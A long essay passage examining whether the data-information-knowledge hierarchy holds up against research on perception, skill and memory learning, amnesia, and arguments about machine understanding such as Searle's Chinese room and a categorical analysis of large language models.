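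Like Dretske's definition of knowledge, this account supports the sequence claim, at least for a single glance. But the converter has to exist before the car moves, and its designer chose the four ranges to suit a gearbox. The pointer's position alone does not determine them. The division between analog and digital also depends on the user. The pointer carries "43 miles per hour" in digital form and "between 25 and 49" in analog form at the same time, so it is the analog stage only relative to the tones. This is again the weak form of distinctness, in which the categories are roles. Dretske adds that conversion isn't enough for knowledge, since the converter doesn't know how fast the car is going.

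### Letters in words

Dretske thought that learning mostly changes what people extract from an experience, while the experience itself stays the same. If knowledge also changes the experience, the order of the hierarchy is harder to defend. Reading offers a good test of whether it does. In a simple bottom-up sequence, a reader identifies letters and then combines them into a word, so the word should not affect how well she identifies each letter.

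People report more letters from a briefly shown word than from a briefly shown random string, but they could be guessing. Someone who sees only "WOR" can guess that the last letter was D or K. *Perceptual Recognition as a Function of Meaningfulness of Stimulus Material* (Reicher, 1969) describes an experiment in which such guesses don't help. Reicher briefly showed people a four-letter word, a four-letter nonword or a single letter, covered it at once with a masking pattern, and offered two letters to choose from. After WORD, the choice might be between D and K. Since WORK is also a word, a person who missed the last letter would be right only half the time, however good her English.

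People still did clearly better with words than with nonwords. They even did better with a word than with a single letter, although the word had four letters and they didn't know which one Reicher would ask about. The advantage is modest, but other researchers have found it too. In 1973 Mezrich repeated the test and found accuracy 6.1 percent higher for words than for single letters. *A bilingual word superiority effect in Irish speakers* (2008) reports an advantage of 9 percent in English and 4 percent in Irish among 49 people, although the difference between the languages was not statistically significant.

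*An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) gives the best-known explanation, a computer model in which information flows both ways. Detectors for strokes excite detectors for letters, which excite detectors for words, and the word detectors then excite the detectors for their own letters. When WORK appears, the WORK detector strengthens the K detector while the reader is still identifying the K. The model also gives pronounceable nonwords an advantage. MAVE, for example, partly excites the detectors for HAVE, GAVE and SAVE, which in turn excite the detectors for A, V and E.

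The experiment does not prove that information flows down from words to letters, though. Suppose the last letter of "WOR_" is smudged, and an R would produce those marks four times as often as a K would. If a reader's knowledge of English makes K fifty times as likely as R there, Bayes' rule gives odds of 50 to 4 in favour of K, a probability of about 93 percent. The calculation is the same whether word knowledge changes the letter stage or is combined with that stage's unchanged output in a later decision. In a historical review, McClelland concedes that the original model missed aspects of the data that simple Bayesian calculations captured, as the psychologist Dominic Massaro had pointed out.

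Mezrich's other result also suggests that the advantage of words arises later than seeing. When a second group said aloud what they had seen and then chose between the two letters, the advantage disappeared. Perhaps people see a single letter about as well as a letter in a word but lose it more easily when the mask arrives, unless they turn it into a sound. On either reading, knowledge of words affects which letters people can report, but it is unclear how early it does so.

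### Instructions for an unnamed task

Knowledge has a larger effect on how people understand a whole text. In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson had students listen to a passage that is hard to follow although every word in it is common. Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* quotes its opening: "The procedure is actually quite simple. First you arrange things into different groups." Some students learned before the passage that the topic was washing clothes, others learned it just afterward, and the rest never learned it. All the students rated how well they understood the passage and wrote down what they remembered of its 18 ideas.

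| Students learned the topic | Understanding (out of 7) | Ideas recalled (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the passage | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| After the passage | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Never | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The students who learned the topic beforehand remembered about twice as much as the others. Those who learned it afterwards did no better than those who never did, although they had been given the same passage and topic as the first group. Listeners apparently needed to know the topic while they heard the passage, because by the end they had forgotten too many of the words to go back and make sense of them.

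Later researchers showed that knowledge can also determine which meaning people find. Physical education students took an ambiguous passage to be about wrestling, though it could equally describe a prison break. Music students took another passage to be about a rehearsal, while others thought it described a card game.

The students without a topic still heard the words, so a defender of the hierarchy can fairly reply that nothing here shows that knowledge alters hearing. But the textbooks place knowledge after information, which most define as data with meaning. The students could get little meaning from the passage without first knowing something about laundry. Presumably all of them knew how to wash clothes, so that knowledge also had to be brought to mind.

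### Can belief change what people see?

Some psychologists hold that knowledge cannot affect the first part of seeing. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, calls this part early vision and argues that a person's expectations, beliefs and wishes cannot influence what it computes. They can act before it, by directing attention, and after it, when the person decides what she is looking at. His most familiar evidence is optical illusions. Two grey bars of identical brightness can look different against different backgrounds, and they still look different to someone who has measured them.

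Many experimenters have reported that belief, desire, emotion or language affects what people see. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl count more than 175 papers since 1995 that make this claim. They argue that none provides compelling evidence and that six recurring flaws explain the results.

One flaw takes its name from the painter El Greco, whose human figures are oddly long. Art historians once suggested that an eye defect made him see the world stretched, but he would have seen his canvas stretched too, so the distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that people who think about an unethical act see the world as darker. The original study had people rate the brightness of a room on a numerical scale, while Firestone and Scholl had them pick a matching grey patch. If everything looked darker, the patches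 would too, and the effect should vanish. People still picked a darker patch, so thinking about the act must have changed their answers rather than how the room looked to them.

Other effects come from what people think the experimenter wants. People who wear a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper, but the effect disappeared when researchers told them the pack held monitoring equipment. Memory explains some other effects. People identify briefly flashed moral words, such as "illegal", more accurately than unrelated words, and the original experimenters concluded that moral words are easier to see. Firestone and Scholl got the same advantage with words for clothing. Related words probably bring one another to mind, whatever the topic.

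These are good reasons to distrust particular studies, but they don't show that belief never affects seeing, a conclusion Firestone and Scholl only call plausible. Their thesis is also narrower than their paper's title suggests, because it excludes changes that come from experience. For instance, when a picture has an ambiguous outline, viewers tend to see the side with a familiar shape, such as a woman's profile, as the object and the other side as background. Turning the picture upside down removes the effect, even for people who know what the shape is. Firestone and Scholl conclude that experience has made vision more sensitive to certain contours and that no belief is involved.

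They could explain in the same way why letters are easier to recognize in words, as the product of eyes and brains that have seen thousands of words. This would preserve the claim that beliefs don't affect early vision, but not the order of the hierarchy, because a reader learned her sensitivity to English spelling before she saw today's page. That sensitivity is closer to know-how than to know-that, so a theory about beliefs can ignore it.

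Pylyshyn's critics also questioned how much his thesis covers. *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999) points out that early vision is at best one component of perception, and that most theories about the role of knowledge in perception concern other components. On any account, Marr used knowledge about gardens when he recognised a brown blob in his lettuce as a rabbit. Edelman (1998), in *No reconstruction, no impenetrability (at least not much)*, disputes the premise, which Pylyshyn shares with Marr, that early vision aims to reconstruct surfaces.

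### Predictions that flow downward

Supporters of predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, reject the one-way picture altogether. They think the higher levels of the brain constantly predict the activity of the levels below. The lower levels send up only the errors (the differences between prediction and input), and the higher levels adjust their predictions to reduce them.

How much an error changes the prediction depends on how reliable each side is. In the simplest version, with uncertainties given as standard deviations,

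estimate = prediction + K × (signal − prediction)

K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₛ²)

Here σₚ is the uncertainty of the prediction and σₛ that of the signal from the senses. A driver in fog expects the car ahead to be 50 metres away, give or take 10, but it looks 80 metres away, give or take 20. K is then 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the estimate is 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 56 metres. In clear weather the view might be accurate to 5 metres, which would raise K to 0.8 and the estimate to 74 metres. Expectation and input are combined at every level, with weights that depend on the conditions, so neither comes first as raw material for the other.

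In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard used a model of this kind to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond their part of the visual field. In the model, the higher level learns from photographs of natural scenes that lines usually continue, so it predicts long lines better than short ones. The cells signal the error in that prediction, so they respond less to a long line.

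The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Firestone and Scholl quote, concluded in 2013 that the lines between perception and cognition become "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing". This goes further than the model of the visual cortex, in which the predictions come from elsewhere in the visual system and not from the person's beliefs. Firestone and Scholl accept that nerve pathways run from higher to lower areas of the brain, but reply that the same areas serve several functions, including imagery and memory, so a descending pathway need not carry beliefs into vision.

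Illusions are still a problem for the strong version. If expectations shaped every stage of perception, knowing that two grey bars match should make them look alike, but they still look different. Defenders answer that the predictions behind the illusion are much firmer than one recent piece of knowledge, so they outweigh it. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that in these cases the person's knowledge does not change what she sees, which is what Pylyshyn claims.

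The dispute is unresolved. *The perception-cognition border* (2021) defends a border built into the mind that lets the results of perception pass freely into reasoning but lets little pass back. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), also defends a real division, but his would survive even if beliefs sometimes affected seeing. He locates it in the format of the representations, which are picture-like in perception and can be made of concepts in thought. This division resembles Dretske's contrast between a photograph and a sentence, and it would not settle the order in which perception and thought influence each other.

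### Matching the stages to the hierarchy

Labelling the image "data", the surfaces "information" and the recognised object "knowledge" runs into difficulty at the first label. Marr counts the image as a representation, because it specifies the light at each point, and a damaged receptor can get that wrong. On that account, the visual system never holds signs without content that it must then give a meaning. Dretske agrees that the senses deliver information from the start. In his theory, the change from sensation to belief is a change in how that information is coded.

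The top label doesn't fit either. Marr's last stage describes an object's shape, and he was impressed by evidence that people can grasp the shape without the meaning. The neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described patients with damage to the left parietal lobe who often could not name an object or say what it was for, but could still show that they had grasped its shape, even from an unusual angle. Patients with damage on the right side could name a pail and explain its use when they saw it from the side, but vehemently denied that it was a pail when they saw it from above. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape and its use in different places, as quite different kinds of thing. Knowing what a pail is for is therefore not a more refined version of seeing its shape, although seeing the shape is one way to recognize a pail.

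The output of perception is not knowledge in the philosophers' sense either. Someone who knows that the two grey bars are the same still sees them as different, so the final product of her visual system is a false experience even though her belief is true.

Perception does run partly from raw input to meaning. Light has to reach the eye before anyone can see a particular pail, and Marr's theory gives good reasons for finding edges before surfaces and surfaces before whole shapes. But these are stages in how a system works out one scene, and that system already has assumptions about light and, in an adult, years of practice.

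Some animals skip most of the stages. Certain cells in a frog's retina respond best to a small dark disc moving back and forth, and a frog that sees one turns and snaps at it. A housefly lands when its view expands fast enough, and Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly represents the surface it lands on. By Ackoff's definition of knowledge as know-how, the fly has some knowledge of landing without first needing a description of the surface.

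## Does one kind of knowledge grow out of another?

A fly that lands without representing the surface below it has know-how that never began as a description. People also have skills they cannot describe, and psychologists have studied whether skills come from facts or facts from skills. They divide memory and knowledge into kinds, mostly in two ways, and seldom use the categories of data, information and knowledge.

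Declarative knowledge consists of facts that a person can recall and state. Procedural knowledge shows only in what she does, such as typing without looking at the keys. These roughly match know-that and know-how. Declarative memory has two kinds, episodic memory for events in one's own life and semantic memory for general facts and the meanings of words. Suppose the caretaker once found the weather station's sensor standing in full sun. Her memory of that morning is episodic, and her knowledge that a sensor in the sun reads too high is semantic. She may still know this long after she has forgotten the morning.

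None of these kinds comes first by definition. But psychologists have proposed that one kind turns into another, and two of the best-known proposals put the kinds in opposite orders.

### From facts to skills

The psychologist John Anderson thought that new skills begin as facts. His *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982) describes a computer model of the mind called ACT, which stores declarative knowledge as a network of facts and procedural knowledge as rules that operate on those facts. The rules have the form "if the goal is this, do that".

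One of his examples is dialling a telephone number. A beginner can dial any number with two rules, one that finds and dials the first digit and one that finds and dials the digit after the one just dialled. She has to keep the number in mind while she uses them. With practice, rules that regularly follow each other merge, so that she dials two digits in one step. If every neighbouring pair merges each time she dials, the seven steps for Mary's number, 432-2815, become four, then two, then one. The digits also become part of the rule, which ends up as "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815". This rule is fast and leaves her free to think about other things, but it works only for Mary's number.

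Anderson saw similar changes in a student learning to write geometry proofs. The student had just read that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed this rule, he reread it, talked his way through each side and angle, and lost his place. A few problems later he picked the rule, as he put it, "Right off the top of my head". Records of a few students thinking aloud can't rule out other explanations, but the theory explains why this student became faster, stopped reciting the rule and began to apply it in one step.

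Anderson also argued that starting with facts is safer. Suppose somebody tells a gullible child, "If you want something, then you can assume it has happened." If this became a rule that directly controlled her behaviour, she would never try to get anything, whereas if she stored it as a fact, she would soon notice that it was false and ignore it.

This is the best support from psychology for the sequence claim, and it ends in know-how, as Ackoff's step from information to knowledge does. But the geometry textbook did not give students the order in which to do things. They could use it only because they already had general procedures, such as going down a list of methods until one works. Where the textbook relied on a procedure they lacked, for checking whether a rule implies a statement, all three students whom Anderson studied needed extra teaching. Because facts became skills only with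 the help of earlier skills, the theory explains how know-how grows but not how it starts.

The finished skill also does not include the facts it came from. Some people can dial a number that they can no longer recite. According to Anderson, they forgot the fact because they stopped using it, but they kept the rule.

### From skills to facts

Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist who trained in Jean Piaget's laboratory in Geneva, found children whose knowledge seemed to develop the other way. In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, she and Inhelder asked 44 children between the ages of about four and a half and nine and a half to balance blocks on a narrow metal bar. Some blocks had their weight spread evenly, some had an extra block visibly glued to one end, and some had metal hidden inside one end. They saw 23 of the children again about a year later.

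Thomas and Johnson (2025) summarize the results by age in *Thinking Developmentally from Constructivism to Neuroconstructivism*. Four- and five-year-olds moved a block along the bar, letting go and catching it, until they felt it balance. Six- and seven-year-olds made more mistakes. They believed that things balance in the middle, and they kept trying the middle even with unevenly weighted blocks. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused to consider the weight, and some could explain that "sometimes it's heavier on one side".

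When a block with hidden metal balanced off-centre, the result was therefore a success for a child who only wanted it to stay up, but a counterexample for a child who believed that blocks balance at their middle. The second child's theory made the result evidence about whether she was right, as a physicist's theory does with an instrument reading.

Karmiloff-Smith later called the process behind this development *representational redescription*. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), a summary of her 1992 book, she defines it as how information in a mind becomes "progressively explicit knowledge to that system". In Ackoff's terms, this reverses the textbook step from information to knowledge, despite the similar wording. The child starts with know-how, which Ackoff calls knowledge, and ends with statements, which belong on his lower levels.

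She found the pattern in other skills too. French-speaking children began to choose the right article ("the" or "a") at four or five. Later they started to correct themselves in mid-sentence, and later still they could give a reason, such as "all the other things aren't books". In another study she asked eight children aged four to six to draw a man with two heads. Seven laboriously drew a second body as well, with its own arms and legs. They could draw a man only as one fixed sequence, which they could not yet break into parts.

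The theory has gaps, many of which Thomas and Johnson list. It doesn't give a mechanism or explain why some skills never become explicit. For example, most adults speak their first language fluently but can't state its grammar. The order also seems to apply to one task at a time, not to the whole child. When Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder gave 22 of the children a second task, building toy railway circuits, some who tested a theory in one task cared only about success in the other.

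Anderson's order and Karmiloff-Smith's can both be right, because his students had a textbook and no practice, while her children had blocks to practise on and nobody to explain them. The same person may learn in both orders. An English speaker says "went" for years before a teacher tells her that the verb is irregular, but when she takes up German she begins with a table of verbs and only later speaks without it. This rules out a single direction for all learning. Karmiloff-Smith's results also weaken the claim that each step up is worth more, since the children who had just formed a theory balanced fewer blocks than those who had none.

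### Learning without remembering the lesson

Evidence from patients with amnesia suggests that a skill doesn't have to begin as facts that the learner keeps. The most famous of these patients, known as H.M., had an operation for epilepsy in 1953 in which a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Afterwards he forgot new events almost at once. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he could learn to trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having tried before.

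For years, researchers treated this as an exception that applied only to movement, as the neuroscientist Larry Squire recalls in an autobiographical essay (Squire, 2020). In 1980 Neal Cohen and Squire showed that it extended beyond movement. In their experiment, described in *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome*, eight patients with amnesia and six people without it read aloud cards with three nouns in mirror writing. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome (a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking), three had amnesia from electroconvulsive therapy, and one had a brain injury. Participants read five blocks of ten cards on each of three days, and again 13 weeks later. Half of the cards were repeated throughout, and the rest were always new.

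The new cards measured skill at reading mirror writing, because nobody could have remembered the words. The patients improved on these at a normal rate. Remembering particular words also helped with the repeated cards, and the patients improved less on those than the other participants did. The patients learned to read mirror writing even though they remembered the task and the words poorly.

Other researchers have found the same with more patients. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues, in *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, tested 28 people with amnesia and 66 without on rotor pursuit, the task of keeping a pointer on a spot on a turning disc. All 28 learned it normally. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that H.M. kept his mirror-tracing skill for a year, and that patients could apply the skill normally to a pattern they hadn't practised.

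Squire and his colleague Stuart Zola-Morgan found a similar split in monkeys. Healthy monkeys need only about ten trials to learn which of two distinct objects hides a reward, but as many as 300 to learn which of two flat patterns does. Monkeys with damage like H.M.'s had trouble with the objects but learned the patterns. If monkeys learned the patterns by first learning facts quickly and then working them over, the damage should have impaired both kinds of learning. Squire and Zola-Morgan compared the slow task to acquiring a skill and the quick one to learning a fact, which is a reasonable interpretation, though monkeys can't report what they know.

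These studies are the strongest evidence of distinctness so far. The same number can serve as data at one time and information at another, but declarative and procedural memory are more deeply distinct, because a person can lose one to injury and largely keep the other. Yet textbooks that define knowledge simply as processed information put both kinds of memory on the same level of the pyramid.

The results refute the idea that know-how continues to depend on facts the person could consult. They are compatible with Anderson's account, because amnesia usually spares immediate memory, such as the ability to repeat a short string of digits. A patient can hold the instructions in mind while practising, and the rules that form then may last after the instructions are forgotten.

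They are also a problem for Ackoff's idea that know-how lets people turn information into instructions. H.M. had acquired know-how, but he could not have written instructions from it, and the next day he didn't know that he had it. Ackoff's definition combines an ability with an understanding of how a system works. The caretaker may have both, but a person can have one without the other.

### Does a cyclist know facts she can't state?

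In his ISKO encyclopedia article *The knowledge pyramid*, Frické uses the example of a bicycle to argue against the step from information to know-how. It is hard to say what information a child needs to learn to ride, and perhaps she needs none in particular. Information can help her ride better, as when a coach tells her to put her weight on the outside pedal in a bend. But it isn't plausible that she balances by searching through rules like "if you want to turn left, lean left". If she did start with such a rule from a book, it would turn into a skill that she can't put into words. This is Anderson's sequence, and Frické's point is that the skill, unlike the rule, can't be stored in a database.

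Philosophers called intellectualists hold that know-how consists of, or at least rests on, know-that. Chess seems to support their view, since a person who knows that bishops move diagonally, and knows the rules for the other pieces, seems to know how to play. They can explain riding a bicycle by appealing to tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi for what people know but can't say. On this account, the cyclist knows the relevant facts but can't state them. Frické suggests that Ackoff's followers need this reply to connect their lower levels with know-how.

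Even if the reply is right, it doesn't support the pyramid. It would make know-how depend on know-that, but the cyclist got her tacit facts by trying to ride, not by processing recorded information. It is also unclear what the tacit facts explain. If the only evidence that she knows them is that she stays upright, then saying she knows them adds nothing to saying she can ride. An intellectualist would do better to point to uses outside the original task, such as the patients' success with a new pattern in the mirror, but better hand-eye coordination would produce that too.

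Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, make a better case for the intellectualists. They think H.M.'s example has "done great harm" because people overlook that he received spoken instructions every time he did the tracing. He used those facts during the task, though he forgot them afterwards. They separate motor acuity, or how precisely somebody moves, from choosing what to do, which takes knowledge.

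They are right that H.M. needed to know what the task was. But if he received the same instructions on the first and third days, the instructions can't explain why he did better on the third. He did better because he had retained something he could not state. Whether that improvement is part of the skill or only a gain in precision depends partly on what "skill" means. Improvement at mirror reading is harder to describe as more precise movement, because the patients could already pronounce the words.

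Another patient's case makes the boundary less clear. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* describes a patient known as L.S.J., who had been skilled in art, music, flying and driving. She could no longer name the artists of famous works or the companies behind logos, but she kept facts connected with doing these four things. Long practice alone doesn't explain this, since famous paintings had also been part of her expertise. Facts that a person uses in a skill seem able to survive with the skill. This is one patient, but her case fits Stanley and Krakauer's view better than it fits a strict separation of the two kinds of memory.

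### Do general facts come from remembered events?

A similar question arises within declarative memory. A schoolchild learns in a lesson that Paris is the capital of France, and by adulthood she has forgotten the lesson but remembers the fact. A natural view is that semantic memory is what remains of many episodic memories after their details are forgotten. Declarative memory would then be a small hierarchy, with general knowledge derived from memories of events.

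In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose cases cast doubt on this. All had damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, one from birth, one by the age of four and one from the age of nine. They remembered very little of their daily lives. Yet they had attended ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) thought there were good reasons to accept the team's conclusion that people need the hippocampus to remember experiences but not to acquire facts.

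In at least some cases, patients learned the facts after the injury. *Developmental amnesia*, by Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues, describes the same combination of poor memory for events and fairly well preserved general knowledge in six children whose brains had lacked oxygen before their first birthday, when they were too young to have learned facts such as the capital of France.

A person can learn from events without remembering them, and a weather station can do something similar. Suppose it stores only the average temperature so far and the number of days. After nine days the average is 26 degrees. On the tenth day the temperature reaches 36, so the station adds a tenth of the difference and stores 26 + (36 − 26)/10 = 27. The average is still exact, though the station never keeps the daily readings. This isn't a model of the brain, but it shows that a general result can depend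 on every event without depending on a record of any of them. In the hierarchy's terms, knowledge can require data without requiring that the data be kept.

H.M.'s case is a problem for this account. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes an experiment in which he tried to learn the meanings of eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". He only had to know the words, not remember the training. Healthy people needed 7.3 trials on average. H.M. had learned none of the words when the experimenters stopped after 20 trials, and they estimated that he would have needed 335.

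H.M. may have done so much worse than the young people because he was an adult when he lost his memory, because his surgeon had removed more than the hippocampus, or both. Squire's experiments with monkeys suggest that the extent of the damage matters, because injuring only the neighbouring cortex impaired memory severely, and more than injuring only the hippocampus. So the hippocampus may be less important for remembering facts than for remembering events, while both depend on the tissue around it.

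People with developmental amnesia also don't learn facts in quite the usual way. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* describes an experiment in which four patients and six healthy people watched short factual videos six times. After each viewing they answered twenty multiple-choice questions, such as which people held mistletoe sacred (the Druids). The patients did almost as well as the healthy people, but the researchers chose this kind of test because the patients are good at recognising answers and much worse at producing them. Recognising "Druids" among four options is easier than recalling it, and someone who can only recognise the answer would not have declarative knowledge in the full sense, which means being able to state the fact at will.

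The relation between the two kinds also changes over time. Steinvorth (2005) contrasts the standard model of memory consolidation with multiple trace theory, which holds that people always need the hippocampus and its surroundings to recall events but gradually stop needing them for general facts. Squire's patient E.P., who had extensive damage in this area, did as well as healthy people who had also moved away when he described and mentally navigated the region he had left as a young man more than fifty years earlier. But he knew nothing of the neighbourhood where he had lived for six years since his illness, and couldn't point towards the ocean two miles off. The damaged structures were therefore necessary for learning a new place but not for remembering one he had learned long before.

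Memory of events also depends on knowledge of general facts. The students who knew in advance that the passage was about washing clothes remembered more of it, and they were recalling an event, the reading they had heard a few minutes earlier. Likewise, the caretaker has to know what a sensor is to remember the one in the sun.

Squire gave up the division into declarative and procedural memory in the 1980s because patients with amnesia kept abilities that were not skills, such as learned reflexes. He now divides memory into declarative and nondeclarative, and nondeclarative memory covers several kinds that depend on different parts of the brain. He draws these kinds of memory as a tree, which fits the evidence better than a pyramid because its branches don't rest on one another. But the tree doesn't show how the kinds of memory affect one another. A skill may start from a fact, and a fact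 may start from a skill or an event, depending on whether the learner first learned about the subject in words or in practice.

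## Does the hierarchy show that machines cannot understand?

The children with the blocks and the students with the geometry textbook ended up understanding something, whichever way they learned it. Whether a computer can do the same is disputed, and some writers try to settle the matter with the hierarchy. Their argument goes like this:

1. Machines handle only data.
2. Understanding lies at a higher stage than data.
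3. Reaching that stage takes something that machines lack.
4. Therefore, machines do not understand.

Ackoff came close to arguing this in 1989. Frické's ISKO article quotes him as saying that people "will never be able to assign" systems that generate wisdom to automata, because he thought wisdom depends on the person who acts. But he accepted that computers infer information, and Frické comments that they can in some sense record and manipulate everything below wisdom. Ackoff's remark therefore supports the argument only for wisdom, the top of the pyramid.

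Other writers put the barrier elsewhere. O'Reilly's *The wisdom hierarchy*, an article from a technology publisher that shares its title with Rowley's review, puts it at the first step. It argues that machines can't climb the hierarchy on their own because they "cannot intuit meaning", and that without meaning everything is just data. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) grants neural networks something like what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which is roughly getting things right reliably without being able to say why, but denies them reflective knowledge and the capacity to reason. The claim that they can't reason is hard to reconcile with models that solve competition problems by writing out the steps. The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026), an article on Islamic thought, puts the barrier at wisdom, as Ackoff did, because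 AI has no intentions and no moral responsibility. The hierarchy doesn't help us choose between these positions, because it doesn't show which step a machine would fail to take.

Other people use the same pyramid to reach the opposite conclusion:

1. Each stage comes from processing the stage below it.
2. Machines can process data on an enormous scale.
3. Therefore, machines that process enough data must arrive at knowledge.

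Few people say outright that the hierarchy shows machines cannot understand. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023) argue that language models extract meaning from patterns in text and relate it to descriptions of the real world, and they call the result artificial wisdom. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) cites Ackoff and Rowley and arranges scientific knowledge in five levels, from raw data to discoveries, as a foundation for building models that can work with all five. But it also says that knowledge comes from qualitative changes, not from accumulating data, so it doesn't claim that more data will be enough.

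The word "must" is the weak point. Even if all knowledge came from data, it wouldn't follow that enough processing always produces knowledge. Every omelette comes from eggs, but most of what one can do to an egg doesn't produce an omelette. Likewise, the clerk who mistyped the rain log was processing data, but the mistyping didn't produce knowledge.

### The Chinese room

The argument against machines depends on what "machines handle only data" means. The phrase could mean that a computer works on symbols according to their form, whatever they stand for. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that this rules out understanding.

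In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle discussed programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI said that such a program literally understood the story.

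Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside pass him a description of restaurants, a story and some questions, all in Chinese, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols back. He becomes so good at this that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concludes that a computer running the program doesn't understand the story either, because it has nothing that he doesn't have. He says the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that they follow formal rules but mean nothing to the computer.

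One of several replies, from researchers at Berkeley, was that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

Searle's answer assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does. That assumption needs care, because people can't always report what their brains have learned. H.M., for example, didn't know that he could trace a star in a mirror. Searle also argues that the Chinese part of him wouldn't know that the word for "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. His opponents think that it would, since it gives sensible answers about hamburgers. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether sensible answers are enough.

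Another reply, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and legs. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply already accepts that symbols alone are not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but nobody has told him so, and he understands no more than before. Again he looks for understanding in the man who follows the rules. On Dretske's theory, the camera's symbols would carry information about the robot's surroundings even if the man knew nothing about it, but carrying information is not enough for knowledge, as the speedometer's converter shows.

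In a third reply, a program copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the nerve cells with water pipes and has the man open and close the valves. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that copying the pattern of firing isn't enough for understanding. He thinks understanding comes from the brain's physical and chemical powers, as photosynthesis comes from the chemistry of chlorophyll, but he doesn't identify those powers.

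Searle's argument is weaker support than it seems for the claim that machines can handle data but can't reach the higher levels of the hierarchy. He denies that the computer's symbols symbolise anything, so on his view they aren't even data by Ackoff's definition.

He also rejects the conclusion that machines cannot understand. Asked whether a machine could think, he answers, "We are precisely such machines." He denies only that running the right program is enough for understanding. He allows that an artificial machine with the right physical powers could understand, and he considers whether such a machine is possible an empirical question.

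### When nobody assigned the meanings

The claim that machines handle only data could also mean that people decide beforehand what everything in the machine stands for. This is true of Tuomi's database of staff and cities, and of Schank's programs, whose programmers wrote the description of restaurants.

During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model so that the model gets better at predicting text. People choose the texts, how to split them into pieces, and which answers to reward, but they don't decide what each number or pattern of numbers will stand for, as a database designer does for each column. Experiments are needed to find out whether the patterns stand for anything.

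Searle's argument doesn't depend on whether programmers wrote a computer's rules or the computer learned them, because he could follow either kind. A critic of language models can also argue that any meaning in their output comes from the people who wrote the training texts, because the words already meant something to those people.

### Two routes from a question to an answer

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, develop this criticism by comparing two routes from a question to a set of propositions. On the human route, a person consults content that people have written and interprets it. On the machine route, she writes a prompt, software cuts it into tokens (short pieces of text), and a trained model produces more tokens. She then reads and interprets these herself, as she does with the written content on the human route.

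They call the model's answer sound if every proposition in it is also one that the human route would yield:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the person's situation, including what she already knows and wants to find out. Suppose she asks what goes into photosynthesis, and the human route yields light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because it includes soil, and they call such a failure a hallucination. Refusing to answer is always sound, because a refusal contains no propositions that could be wrong.

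Two people in different situations may also type the same prompt, as when someone in Lisbon and someone in Oslo both ask "How warm was July?" If the model gets nothing but the prompt, its answer is safe for both people only if it keeps to what both would have concluded.

Soundness in this sense is different from truth. In one of their examples, a customer service chatbot for the payments company Klarna gives correct advice about programming, but the answer fails the test because the company's own content doesn't cover programming. A false answer passes if the human content contains the same mistake.

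Building a model also reverses the textbook order, because the tokens come from text that already meant something to the people who wrote it. Floridi and his co-authors define data as strings of these tokens, and their definitions of information and knowledge stay close to Floridi's earlier ones.

The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how symbols come to be connected with the things they stand for. Their main conclusion is that the model gets around this problem without solving it. In their diagram, an arrow from the person to the world represents experience, such as seeing that snow is white. The model has no such arrow and relies instead on text by people who have seen snow.

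They consider the objection that meaning might come from how a system's internal states relate to one another, which could be true of a model as well as a person. They reply that human concepts also depend on the senses and on belonging to a community where people can ask one another for reasons. This is a plausible account of what a model trained only on text lacks. Most people also know only from reading or hearing it that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but unlike the model, they have lived in a town and dealt with a government.

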